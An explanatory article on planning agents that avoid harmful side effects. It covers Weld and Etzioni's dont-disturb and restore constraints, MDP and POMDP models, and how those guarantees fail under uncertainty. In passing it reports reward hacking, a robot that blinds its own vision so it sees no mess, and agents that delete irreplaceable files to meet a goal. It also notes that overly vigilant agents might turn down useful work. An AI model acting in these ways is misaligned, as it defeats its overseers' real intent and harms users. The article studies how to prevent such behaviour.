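# Safe planning and the avoidance of side effects when actions have uncertain outcomes

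## What is a side effect, and how does a planning agent describe the world it acts in?

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. In this field, a side effect is a change that an agent causes by carrying out its plan but that is not part of its goal. Research on side effects looks for ways for agents to reach their goals without damaging things that nobody thought to include in those goals.

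Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed the first framework for avoiding side effects in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They began with two scenarios. In the first, a construction robot is told to fill a pothole. It repairs the hole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the second, a software agent, which they call a softbot, is told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. Weld and Etzioni concluded that some ways of satisfying an order are worse than others, and that an agent should sometimes refuse.

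*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) defines a side effect as any change that results from executing a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe, whether the change is good or bad. In one of the paper's examples, a robot still has a screwdriver when it finishes its task, which may suit the robot but hinder others who need it. A side effect is negative if it harms someone's interests, so the same change can be negative for one person and harmless or welcome for another.

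Real systems produce more mundane negative side effects than those in Asimov's stories. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another of its examples is a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because driving fast through puddles minimises travel time. Some side effects are reversible, such as a mark on a wall that can be painted over, while others, such as a broken vase, are not. Some are also unavoidable, so if every road to the destination has puddles, someone has to decide how much splashing is acceptable to make the trip.

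A side effect differs from a task failure. If the construction robot had left the hole open, it would have failed at its task, and anyone inspecting the road would have noticed at once. But Saisubramanian and colleagues also count some undesired effects that stop the agent from finishing. For example, self-driving cars in Boston, programmed not to hit obstacles, stopped for seagulls in the street because the cars' software did not include the fact that edging forward scares birds away. Most research concerns damage that doesn't stop the agent from finishing, and designers find this kind of damage harder to anticipate.

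Side effects also differ from accidents during learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine learning accidents by where the design went wrong, using an office-cleaning robot as its example. A robot that knocks over a vase because that route is quicker has the wrong objective, and would still knock it over after perfect learning on unlimited data. A robot that pushes a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop may have the right objective but not know enough yet. The paper calls preventing such accidents safe exploration. It also distinguishes side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats its purpose. A robot that switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess leaves the office dirty, whereas the robot that breaks the vase still cleans the office.

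### The disk agent's world in symbols

Classical planners describe the world with fluents, which are facts that can become true or false. A small version of the disk agent's world needs three: exists(paper) means the file is on the disk, taped(paper) means a copy is on tape, and below90 means disk use is under 90%. A state is the set of fluents that are true at one moment, and the planner treats all other fluents as false. The agent starts in the state {exists(paper)}, where the file is on the disk, there is no copy on tape, and the disk is too full.

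In the widely used representation called STRIPS, an action consists of three lists. The precondition list Pre holds the fluents that must be true before the agent can act, the add list Add holds those that the action makes true, and the delete list Del holds those that it makes false. If the paper is large enough for its removal to solve the problem, the disk agent has these two actions:

| Action | Pre | Add | Del |
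|---|---|---|---|
| backup(paper) | exists(paper) | taped(paper) | none |
| delete(paper) | exists(paper) | below90 | exists(paper) |

The state that results from taking action a in state s is

δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), provided that Pre(a) ⊆ s.

The planner removes the deleted fluents from the state and puts in the added ones. Everything else stays the same, a convention known as the frame assumption.

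A goal G is also a set of fluents, here {below90}. A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and it solves the problem if every fluent in G is true in the final state. The plan ⟨delete(paper)⟩ ends in {below90}, and the plan ⟨backup(paper), delete(paper)⟩ ends in {taped(paper), below90}. Both solve the problem, but a planner that prefers short plans will choose the first, which deletes the file without backing it up.

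An agent that minimised the number of side effects would skip the backup in this example. Under the STRIPS version of Klassen and colleagues' definition, a side effect is any fluent whose truth value differs between the first and last states without the goal requiring it. The destructive plan has one side effect, the loss of the file from the disk. The careful plan has two, because it also creates a copy on tape, which the goal does not require. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the plain count does not separate negative changes from other changes, and that a designer who wants to separate them has to weight some fluents more heavily.

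The choice of fluents also matters. Without taped(paper) in the vocabulary, the two plans would end in the same state, so no planner could use the outcome to choose between them. People usually write planning domains by hand for one task and often leave out the symbols needed to represent a side effect. Klassen and colleagues suspect that this is one reason classical planning research paid little attention to incomplete objectives.

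### What a goal leaves open

With n fluents there are 2ⁿ possible states, and a goal that requires one fluent to be true is satisfied in half of them. Even a small model of the disk, with 20 fluents, has 1,048,576 states, of which 524,288 satisfy the goal {below90}. These include states in which every paper is safe and states in which every paper is gone, and all of them satisfy the goal equally well.

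Amodei and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning, where a numerical reward usually takes the place of a goal. Their example is a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They argue that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, so it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain on the task. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot could also damage the walls, the electrical sockets and many other things, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. The designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

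They also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves and a disruption tends to undo that. They argue this from plausibility and offer no measurements. Their argument explains why many later methods treat change itself as potentially harmful.

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues remark that the difficulty seems related to the frame problem, which is how to describe an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged. STRIPS handles this by assuming that anything omitted from an action's lists stays the same. Goals have no such default, so a plan counts as a success whether a fluent the goal omits ends up true or false. Weld and Etzioni's two constraints fill part of this gap. Dont-disturb forbids the agent from ever making a protected condition false, while restore requires only that the condition hold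 again at the end, unless the goal rules it out.

### Chance, outside events and limited observation

So far we have assumed that every action works, that nobody else changes the disk, and that the agent knows the whole state. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

Actions may have stochastic outcomes, meaning several possible results, each with a probability. Suppose that the backup command writes a good copy 95% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The plan ⟨backup(paper), delete(paper)⟩ then destroys the only copy in 5% of runs, because a fixed sequence continues to the deletion even when the backup has failed. The agent does better with a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation it may face. One policy for the disk agent is to run the backup whenever the file has no copy on tape, and to delete the file only when it has one. This policy repeats a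 failed backup and never deletes the only copy. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, also abandon fixed sequences because they may only rarely run as expected in a stochastic world.

The world may also undergo exogenous changes, which the agent did not cause. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. While the mailbox is empty, mail arrives with probability 0.2 at each step, wherever the robot is. Modellers often fold such events into the probabilities of the agent's own actions, so that if the mailbox is empty, "move to the hallway" leads to a full mailbox with probability 0.2. This is convenient for predicting the next state, but modellers can no longer tell from the combined probability which changes the robot caused.

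Keeping actions and events apart preserves that information but requires a rule for combining them. Boutilier and colleagues show why the rule can be awkward with the example of a glass of water on a table. The water spills if a robot lifts one side of the table or if something else lifts the other side, but not if both sides rise at once.

Finally, observation may be partial, meaning that the agent receives incomplete or noisy information about the state. When the office robot checks the mailbox, its sensor reports mail with probability 0.92 if mail is waiting and 0.05 if the box is empty. Outside the mailroom, the sensor always reports no mail. The disk agent could have a similar problem. If the tape catalogue lists a copy that the drive can no longer read, the rule "delete the file only when it has a copy on tape" depends on a fact the agent cannot see.

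### Markov decision processes and beliefs

The standard model for uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling and colleagues define it as a tuple (S, A, T, R):

- S contains the states the world can be in, of which there are finitely many.
- A contains the actions the agent can choose from, also finitely many.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
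- R(s, a) is the reward that the agent can expect immediately for taking action a in state s.

The probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. This is the Markov property. An agent in an MDP may be unsure what its next action will do, but it always sees which state it is in, so its policy π can assign an action π(s) to each state s. The long-run worth of the policy from that state is

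V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest V from every starting state.

T can include exogenous events. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, classical planning is the special case of this model in which each action has at most one possible result and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Replacing goals with rewards does not by itself address side effects. If R rewards the disk agent only for free space, losing a paper lowers V only if it makes free space harder to obtain later.

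A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds two elements, giving (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). Ω is a finite set of observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′. Because the agent cannot see the state directly, it keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in. The disk agent might hold a belief of 0.9 that the copy on tape is readable. It updates its belief after every action and observation, and its policy assigns actions to beliefs. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent with a correctly computed belief needs no other record of the past. They also do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both, as when test-reading the tape takes time and changes the agent's belief.

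### Three properties of a model

The guarantees a planner can give about side effects depend on whether its model is deterministic, static and fully observed. Dana Nau's 2007 survey of automated planning defines these terms. A model is deterministic if each action or event leads from a given state to at most one next state. It is static if it contains no events outside the agent's control, so the world changes only when the agent acts. It is fully observed if the agent has complete knowledge of the state.

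Weld and Etzioni assumed a deterministic and static world and an agent with complete and correct information about its starting state. Such an agent can compute the final state of any plan, and therefore all of the plan's side effects, before it acts, and it does not need to observe the world while carrying out the plan.

- Without determinism, one plan has several possible lists of side effects, each with its own probability, and the designer has to settle how much risk is acceptable.
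- Without a static world, a comparison of the first and last states mixes the agent's changes with everybody else's.
- Without full observation, the agent may not know whether the thing it should protect is still intact.

The properties vary independently. A disk on which every command works perfectly is still not static if other people are saving files to it.

Classical planning keeps all three, and Nau judged that this excludes most problems of practical interest, including the control of Mars rovers. The simplification remains a common starting point. *Learning with Deterministic Models* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for a planning textbook, still lists a static world with one actor and no uncertainty among the classical assumptions. Weld and Etzioni ranked how to weaken their assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important open question at the end of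 their paper.

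## How did the first safe planner keep an agent from causing harm?

Weld and Etzioni gave the planner a list of conditions to protect. Planners already checked that one action in a plan did not interfere with another, and Weld and Etzioni extended this check to catch actions that would break a protected condition. Other approaches in 1994 could express more about harm, but they were harder to compute or to reuse.

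One alternative was a utility function, which ranks possible states from worse to better. A designer could rank every state in which irreplaceable files are gone near the bottom, and the planner would look for the plan with the best outcome. The ranking can also capture differences of degree, such as losing ten files being worse than losing one. But it turns planning into optimisation, so the planner may have to examine every plan to find the best one instead of stopping at the first that achieves its goal. Weld and Etzioni wanted a satisficing agent, one that accepts any plan that achieves its goal and meets its constraints.

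They also considered temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what is true at which times. A designer could define harm in such a language, and the agent would have to prove each action harmless before taking it. They thought this approach elegant but computationally intractable. Two planners of the period, ILP and ZENO, already accepted goals about intervals of time but seemed too inefficient for the purpose.

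Other researchers were building reactive agents, which respond to the current situation without planning ahead. Engineers might make such an agent safe by carefully designing how it interacts with its surroundings, but they would have to repeat the work for every goal the agent might receive and for every user with a different notion of harm.

Weld and Etzioni restricted what a designer can say about harm. They compared this to earlier work in knowledge representation, which had sped up logical inference by limiting the language for stating facts. They offered their formalisation of Asimov's law as an illustration of the technical problems the law raises, and did not claim it was the right one.

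### What the framework assumes

The framework makes the classical assumptions that the world is deterministic, static and fully known. It also assumes that actions are atomic, meaning that each one happens as an indivisible step. This matters because the framework checks the world only between actions. If a single command removed a file and wrote it back before finishing, the model would have no state in which the file was missing, even though it was briefly gone.

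Weld and Etzioni also assume that designers list every effect of an action in its description. They ban general laws about the world, such as "a block is clear if nothing is on it", which would require the planner to work out the indirect effects of every action, a difficulty known as the ramification problem. The description of moving block A from block B to block C, for example, must include both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. The safety check relies on these lists of effects, so it will miss any harm that the designer left out.

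The action descriptions are otherwise richer than the STRIPS lists in the disk example. They use a language called ADL, which lets an action have conditional effects (ones that happen only in certain circumstances) and affect every object of some kind. For instance, moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it.

### Dont-disturb: conditions that no action may break

The paper's main example of a dont-disturb constraint protects files: every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk. With the fluents of the disk example, the constraint is

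dont-disturb(taped(f) ∨ exists(f)),

where ∨ means "or" and the variable f stands for any file.

The formal definition compares the initial state with the state after each action. Let W₀ describe the initial state, and let Wⱼ describe the state after the j-th action of the plan A₁, …, Aₙ. A substitution θ replaces the variables in a condition C with particular objects, so Cθ is one instance of C, such as taped(paper.tex) ∨ exists(paper.tex). The symbol ⊨ means "entails". The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

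if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

In the disk example, paper.tex exists at the start, so its instance of the condition is true in W₀. If the agent deletes the file without backing it up, both halves of the condition are false in W₁ and the plan breaks the constraint. If the agent backs the file up first, both halves are true in W₁, and the tape copy keeps the condition true in W₂, after the deletion.

The agent only has to avoid new violations. Suppose a constraint requires all files belonging to a user named Gore to be read-protected. If other people can already read Gore's .plan file when the agent receives its command, the agent may leave that file as it is, but it may not make any of Gore's other files readable.

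This rule prevents a designer from giving the agent contradictory constraints. An ordinary constraint requires C to be true during some interval, so the agent may have to make C true, and it may be impossible to satisfy two such constraints together. Weld and Etzioni note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of ordinary constraints is consistent, because it could also decide whether any given formula of first-order logic can be true. Dont-disturb constraints protect only instances that are all true in the initial state, so an agent can satisfy any set of them by doing nothing.

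Weld and Etzioni also allow dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", and interpret it as an order never to change whether P is true of any object. The definition above gives this result only if each side of the ∧ counts as a separate constraint, one protecting the objects for which P is true and the other protecting those for which it is false. As a single condition it would protect nothing, because no consistent initial state entails a contradiction.

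Constraints can be consistent with one another and still conflict with the goal. For example, a designer who forbids the agent from making P true and from making P false rules out every goal that requires changing P.

Because the definition always refers to the initial state, the agent may also delete things it made itself. A temporary file that did not exist at the start had no copy on tape then either, so its instance of the condition was false in W₀. The agent may therefore delete the file when it no longer needs it.

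### Restore: conditions to put back at the end

Dont-disturb is too strict for many everyday conditions. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and nobody minds as long as it compresses them again afterwards. For such cases Weld and Etzioni introduced restore, which concerns only the final state. A plan with goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

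Under restore(compressed(f)), every file that was compressed at the start must be compressed again at the end, unless the goal directly contradicts this. For example, if the user asks for an uncompressed copy of the report in place of the compressed one, the agent does not have to compress it again. As with dont-disturb, the starting point is the state in which the agent receives its command, so the agent does not have to clean up after anyone else.

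In the paper's terms, an agent is safe if it respects all of its dont-disturb constraints and tidy if it respects all of its restore constraints. Dont-disturb constraints take priority over the goal, so the agent should refuse an order to free disk space if the only way to do so is to delete valuable files without a backup. The goal takes priority over restore constraints, so the agent should carry out a command even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed.

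This ranking permits more than the exception in the restore formula does. The exception lets an agent leave a condition unrestored only if the goal logically rules out that condition, and a command to find a message does not rule out compressed files. An agent that can find the message only by leaving a file uncompressed will therefore violate the restore constraint, but under the ranking it should still find the message.

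The ranking also ignores how serious the harm is and how urgent the order is. A dont-disturb constraint against scratching the floor would stop a robot from dragging a cabinet away from a fire exit, however urgent the order. Under a restore constraint, the robot would scratch the floor for any order it could not carry out otherwise. Weld and Etzioni listed such trade-offs among their open questions and asked whether an agent could handle them without computationally demanding decision-theoretic methods.

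### How a planner detects threats

The safety check extends the way planners such as UCPOP handle conflicts between actions. UCPOP works backwards from the goal. It picks a condition the plan still needs, finds an action or an initial fact that supplies it, and records the connection as a causal link. As a partial-order planner, it leaves two actions unordered until it has a reason to order them. If another action might undo a linked condition before the plan has used it, UCPOP treats that action as a threat. It then reorders the actions, adds a subgoal, or restricts which objects the plan's variables can stand for.

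Penberthy and Weld, in *UCPOP*, illustrate this with a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck. All three are at home, and the paycheck is in the briefcase. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. UCPOP adds an action to move the briefcase to the office, but this would take the paycheck along. It therefore adds the subgoal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase, and achieves it by adding an action to take the paycheck out. It also adds an action to put the dictionary in.

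UCPOP protects the paycheck only because the paycheck is part of the goal. If the goal had covered only the briefcase and the dictionary, its plan could have left the paycheck in the briefcase and moved it to the office as a side effect. Penberthy and Weld proved that UCPOP is sound, meaning that every plan it returns achieves the goal. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, point out that a sound planner can still be unsafe.

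Dont-disturb constraints let a designer protect conditions that the goal does not mention. A partial-order plan can allow its actions to run in several orders, so Weld and Etzioni count it as safe only if every allowed order satisfies the constraints.

### Four repairs for a dangerous action

Before the planner adds an action, it tests each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint. The function violation(E, C) returns the condition under which effect E would break constraint C. This is "false" if the two can never conflict and "true" if they always do. For example, if E makes P false and C is P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q, because C is then broken only if Q is also false.

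Suppose that the softbot has to free disk space and considers the command rm paper.tex, which deletes the file. The test gives

violation(¬exists(paper.tex), taped(f) ∨ exists(f)) = ¬taped(paper.tex).

The deletion would break the constraint if the file has no copy on tape. Whenever the test returns anything other than "false", the planner has to apply one of four repairs:

| Repair | When it is available | What the planner does | For rm paper.tex |
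|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect is already true in the initial state | Adds the action unchanged | Not available, because the file exists at the start |
| Confront | The effect happens only if some condition S is true | Adds the action and the subgoal ¬S | Not available, because the deletion is unconditional |
| Evade | The effect does harm only if some condition R is true afterwards | Adds the action and a subgoal that keeps R false | Available: copy the file to tape first |
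| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the subgoal | Available |

Taking the paycheck out of the briefcase is an example of confrontation. Moving the briefcase also moves the paycheck only if the paycheck is inside, so the planner makes sure it isn't. The effect of deleting a file doesn't depend on a condition like this, so the planner is left with evasion and refusal.

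To evade the threat, the planner must ensure that taped(paper.tex) is true after the deletion. It uses goal regression to work out what must be true beforehand. The rm command does not affect the tape, so a copy must already be on tape when the command runs. The planner adds taped(paper.tex) as a subgoal and finds that backup(paper.tex), which copies the file to tape, achieves it. The backup needs the file to exist, which it does at the start, so the planner puts the backup before the deletion. Without the constraint, a planner designed to favor short plans would skip the backup.

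The protection continues after the deletion. If the planner later considers erasing the tape for another goal, the test returns ¬exists(paper.tex). The file is no longer on the disk, so the planner has to erase the tape earlier, restore the file first, or not erase the tape at all.

Regression also identifies actions that would undo the preparation. Suppose a command called purge deletes both a file and its tape copy. Backing up the file first would then be useless. Regressing taped(paper.tex) through the purge shows that no earlier action could preserve the copy, so the planner must reject the purge.

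If the softbot has no tape drive, it has to refuse to run `rm paper.tex` too. It can still look for other ways to free space, such as deleting files that already have copies on tape. If it finds none, it refuses the user's order.

The paper's version of disavowal can allow a plan that violates a constraint. Suppose paper.tex starts out on tape but not on the disk. A plan could copy the file to the disk, erase the tape and then delete the file from the disk. The planner accepts the erasure because the file is on the disk at that point. It then accepts the deletion by disavowal, because the file was missing from the disk at the start. The file ends up in neither place, although the constraint was true in the initial state. Designers can fix this by allowing disavowal only if the whole protected condition was false at the start. Constraints on a single fact do not have this problem, because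 if the effect was already true, the constraint was already broken.

### What safety costs

Weld and Etzioni calculated that each call to the violation function, which performs the safety test, takes O(ec) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to e times c. The number e is how many individual facts the action's effects make true or false. The number c is the size of the constraint, counting every fact in it, after the designer has rewritten it as a list of "or" statements that must all be true. Checking an action with four effects against a constraint with two facts therefore takes about eight comparisons.

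The cost of a repair depends on its kind:

- Disavowal takes time proportional to the size of the initial state.
- Confrontation takes time proportional to the size of the condition S.
- Evasion takes as long as regressing the condition R through the action.
- Refusal takes constant time.

The planner does this work each time it extends a plan. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how many plans the planner would have to consider. Refusing an action can speed up the search by leaving fewer options to explore. But it may also remove the easy solutions, so that the planner has to search much deeper for a safe one or never stops. Confrontation and evasion can add subgoals that need further planning. The paper's polynomial-time claim therefore applies to detecting potential harm, not to finding a safe plan.

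Later researchers have tried to recognise hopeless plans sooner. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied planning with an avoid condition, which must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the condition becoming true, so it can abandon them early. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than only discarding states in which the condition was already true. An avoid condition is stricter than a dont-disturb constraint because it must be false from the start.

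The planner can also miss safe plans. UCPOP often adds an action before choosing the object it applies to, as in "delete some file". The violation function may then return an overly broad condition, and the planner may reject a harmless action. Weld and Etzioni show that this does not lead to unsafe plans, but the planner is no longer guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists. They believed that restoring this guarantee would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

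The paper contains definitions, algorithms and this complexity analysis, but no benchmark. In their softbot article of July 1994, Etzioni and Weld described the safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". The closest measurements are for UCPOP without safety constraints. Penberthy and Weld ran it on a 1990s IBM workstation, where it solved the briefcase problem in 0.51 seconds after considering 12 partial plans, and a harder block-stacking problem in 2.41 seconds after considering 20. The underlying planner could therefore handle small problems quickly, but these timings don't show how much the safety test would slow it down.

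### Cleaning up in two phases

For restore constraints, Weld and Etzioni proposed a separate algorithm with two phases. In the first, the planner finds a safe plan for the goal and ignores tidiness. In the second, it uses the violation function to test the effects of each action in that plan against the restore constraints. If an action may break a condition that was true at the start, the planner adds that condition as a clean-up goal. If an effect applies to many objects at once, the planner adds a clean-up goal for each object whose condition was true at the start. It then extends the plan to achieve these goals, dropping any that turn out to be impossible.

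In the mail example, the first phase produces a plan to uncompress the old mail files and search them for the message. The test detects that uncompressing makes compressed(f) false for files that were compressed at the start. The planner then sets compressed(f) as a goal for each of these files and adds commands to recompress them after the search.

Cleaning up can also make a new mess. A robot that wipes the kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore tests each clean-up action in the same way. It may have the robot sweep the floor afterwards or catch the crumbs as they fall.

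The algorithm can miss a tidy plan because its first phase ignores how easily each mess can be undone. Suppose a robot has to fetch a document from a locked cabinet and can either force the lock or use a key. If a restore constraint covers the lock and the robot cannot repair it, only the plan with the key is tidy. But in the first phase the planner may choose to force the lock, perhaps because this takes fewer steps. In the second phase it finds no way to repair the lock and drops the clean-up goal, so the robot breaks the lock although it could have used the key. The planner could revise its first choice whenever cleaning up fails, but Weld and Etzioni feared that it might then have to search through every possible way of achieving the goal.

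They reported that this problem did not arise in the cases they had investigated, and gave two reasons. First, most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. An uncompress command reverses a compress command, and a few actions will clean up most messes in a kitchen. Second, people have arranged many environments to make tidying easy, for example by installing dishwashers or writing commands that users can undo.

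Their other reason is a conjecture that a planner can usually achieve clean-up goals one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier ones. Putting the scissors away, for instance, does not usually stop a robot from closing a drawer somewhere else. If the conjecture is right and the messy actions are easily reversible, tidying adds work only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals, which grows in proportion to the length of the original plan. If a clean-up goal is impossible, the planner may never stop searching for a way to achieve it.

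The argument about reversibility is plausible for compressed files and dirty dishes, but Weld and Etzioni don't report how often it holds. It is least helpful for the worst damage, because the algorithm treats a broken lock or a shattered vase as one more clean-up goal that it can drop. To protect such things firmly, a designer has to put them under dont-disturb, and so must know in advance which changes the agent can't reverse.

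### Thrift and vigilance

Neither constraint deals well with resources the agent has to use up. A cook cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a dont-disturb constraint on the eggs would forbid the omelette. A restore constraint would not limit how many eggs the cook breaks, because nobody can put an egg back together and the goal takes priority. Weld and Etzioni suggested a further constraint, min-consume, to make the agent use as little of a valuable resource as possible, and called such an agent thrifty. But to find the thriftiest plan, the agent may have to examine every plan that achieves the goal. They had avoided utility functions for the same reason. They left the problem to future work and hoped that existing research on resource management in planning would help.

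Weld and Etzioni also considered the second half of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They called an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves. Prompts that asked users whether they really wanted to delete all their files were already a primitive form of vigilance. A designer could go further by adding an argument to dont-disturb and restore that specifies whose actions the constraint covers. With "self", the constraints would work as before. With "Sam", the agent would clean up after Sam and try to stop Sam from breaking protected conditions. With "everyone", it would do this for all other agents.

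Weld and Etzioni raised several objections to their own proposal. The agent does not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might undo changes they made on purpose. If Sam has uncompressed some files to work on them, a vigilant agent might compress them again before Sam has finished. Weld and Etzioni also suspected that users would find vigilance extremely annoying. In a complex world, an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

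Etzioni and Weld worked on both the safety framework and the softbot, but the softbot does not meet the framework's assumption of complete information. They describe its knowledge of people on the internet as "radically incomplete". If the softbot knows of only one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it cannot conclude that there are no others, so it has to run a command that lists them all before it sends that Mitchell a confidential memo.

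## What fails outside a static, fully known world, and what did the first successors change?

The softbot that knows of only one Mitchell violates the 1994 framework's assumption of complete information. Other agents violate other assumptions, and each violation makes the guarantee fail in a different way. Under dont-disturb, if the initial description W₀ entails an instance of the protected condition, the description Wⱼ after every action j must entail that instance too. The planner works out every Wⱼ before the agent acts, using only W₀ and the descriptions of the agent's own actions. The definition therefore protects the real files only if W₀ is complete, the actions have their listed effects, and nobody else modifies the disk.

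### An action that sometimes fails

Suppose that the backup command silently fails 5% of the time, reporting success whether or not it has written a readable copy. Its description still lists taped(f) as an effect. The planner therefore predicts a copy on tape after the backup, finds the constraint satisfied after the deletion, and accepts the plan "back up, then delete". If the agent treats 20 files this way and the failures are independent, the probability that it loses at least one is

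1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The plan is safe on paper, but if the failures are independent, it is more likely than not to destroy at least one file. If the failures share a cause, such as a broken tape drive, the agent loses all 20 files in 5% of runs and none in the rest. The average loss is one file per run in both cases.

More backups reduce the risk but never remove it. With two independent backups of each file, the probability of losing at least one of the 20 files falls to about 4.9%, and with three, to about 0.25%.

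The definition allows only one state after each action, so a designer has to decide how to apply it when several are possible. If the constraint must hold in every possible outcome, the planner can no longer use the backup to evade the threat, because no condition it can set up beforehand guarantees that the command will work. It therefore can't delete any file that has no copy. If the constraint must hold only in the most likely outcome, the 64% risk returns. Later planners set an explicit limit on the probability of harm.

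Weld and Etzioni did not include determinism among the assumptions they most wanted to weaken, but one unreliable command is enough to make their method's plan for the disk agent fail.

### Changes that other people make

Now suppose that every command works but a colleague shares the disk and the tape. After the agent backs up the paper, the colleague overwrites the tape. The agent then deletes the paper as planned. The predicted state W₂ still contains the tape copy, because no action in the plan erased it, but both copies are actually gone.

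If a designer applies the definition to the states the agent observes instead of the ones it predicts, the agent becomes responsible for changes that other people make. If the colleague deletes a file that has no backup, the condition was true at the start and is false now, so the agent has broken its constraint even if it did nothing. Weld and Etzioni's guarantee that an agent can satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing holds only in a static world.

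The constraint does not protect files that did not exist in W₀. In a static world, this only lets the agent delete its own temporary files, but on a shared disk it also lets the agent delete a chapter that the colleague saved after the agent received its order.

The definition of restore has a similar weakness. If Sam uncompresses a file to edit it while the agent is working, the definition requires the file to be compressed again when the agent finishes. The two-phase algorithm would leave Sam's file alone, because it checks only the effects of the agent's own actions for messes. To judge its own effects in a changing world, an agent needs an estimate of what would have happened without it. Later researchers build this estimate into a baseline.

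### Facts that the agent lacks

The constraint protects an instance only if W₀ entails that instance. Suppose the disk holds a file, thesis.tex, in a folder the agent has never listed. If W₀ does not specify whether the file exists, it does not entail taped(thesis.tex) ∨ exists(thesis.tex). The "if" part of the definition is then false, so a plan that deletes everything in the folder satisfies the constraint. A planner that treats every unlisted fact as false also accepts the deletion. It assumes the file is already missing, so it applies disavowal, the repair for effects that are already true at the start.

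False information does the same damage. If W₀ lists a tape copy as good when it is unreadable, the planner detects no threat in deleting the original.

Some gaps in the agent's knowledge are harmless. If the agent knows that a file is on the disk or on tape, but not which, W₀ still entails the whole condition. The planner cannot show that the condition survives a deletion, so it must first ensure there is a tape copy.

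A stricter definition would require the plan to preserve the condition in every state that the agent's information allows. An agent that did not know what was in the folder would then have to list the contents and back them up before deleting anything. But this agent could do very little until it had looked around. Planners that work with beliefs weigh the effort of looking against the chance that it will prevent a mistake.

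### Harms that nobody listed

The definition also takes the condition C as given, so it assumes that somebody has already listed the harms. Weld and Etzioni did not state this fourth assumption. If the only constraint concerned backups, an agent would still be allowed to make every file unreadable to its owner, even if its commands always worked as expected, nobody else was in the office and it knew everything about the disk.

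Not knowing which side effects people mind is a separate gap from the other three. Better sensors would let the pothole robot locate its oil slick exactly, but it still wouldn't know that drivers would mind the slick. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, has the agent ask its user which side effects are safe, using as few questions as possible. The first three successors to the 1994 framework left people to list the side effects that matter and worked on other gaps.

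### Checking a plan again after the agent learns

Gordon (2000), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, considered agents that change their plans after deployment. Designers cannot foresee every circumstance, so an agent may have to adapt, but a safety check on the old plan does not cover the new one.

Gordon's example of a harmful adaptation came from a 1991 report in the *New York Times*. When New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its generators to the local grid. This overloaded the grid and cut off AT&T's own power. Its regional communications network broke down, the failure spread across the country, and air travel stopped. People made that decision, but Gordon expected software to make more such decisions in the future.

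Her agents store their plans as finite-state automata, in which states stand for subtasks and edges specify which actions move the agent from one subtask to another. In her running example, one rover collects samples on a distant planet, a second rover carries them to a lander, and the lander transmits data to Earth. Each machine observes what the others do, so an edge in one plan can depend on another machine's action.

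A program called a model checker searches all the states that the plan can reach and tests whether a property, such as "never delete a user's file", always holds. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample. Gordon's agents use it in a cycle:

1. Designers write the initial plans or evolve them in simulation.
2. The model checker tests the plans, and designers repair any that fail.
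3. The agents start work and change their plans when circumstances require it.
4. One agent runs the check again after every change.
5. If the new plan fails, the counterexample guides the choice of a different change or a repair.

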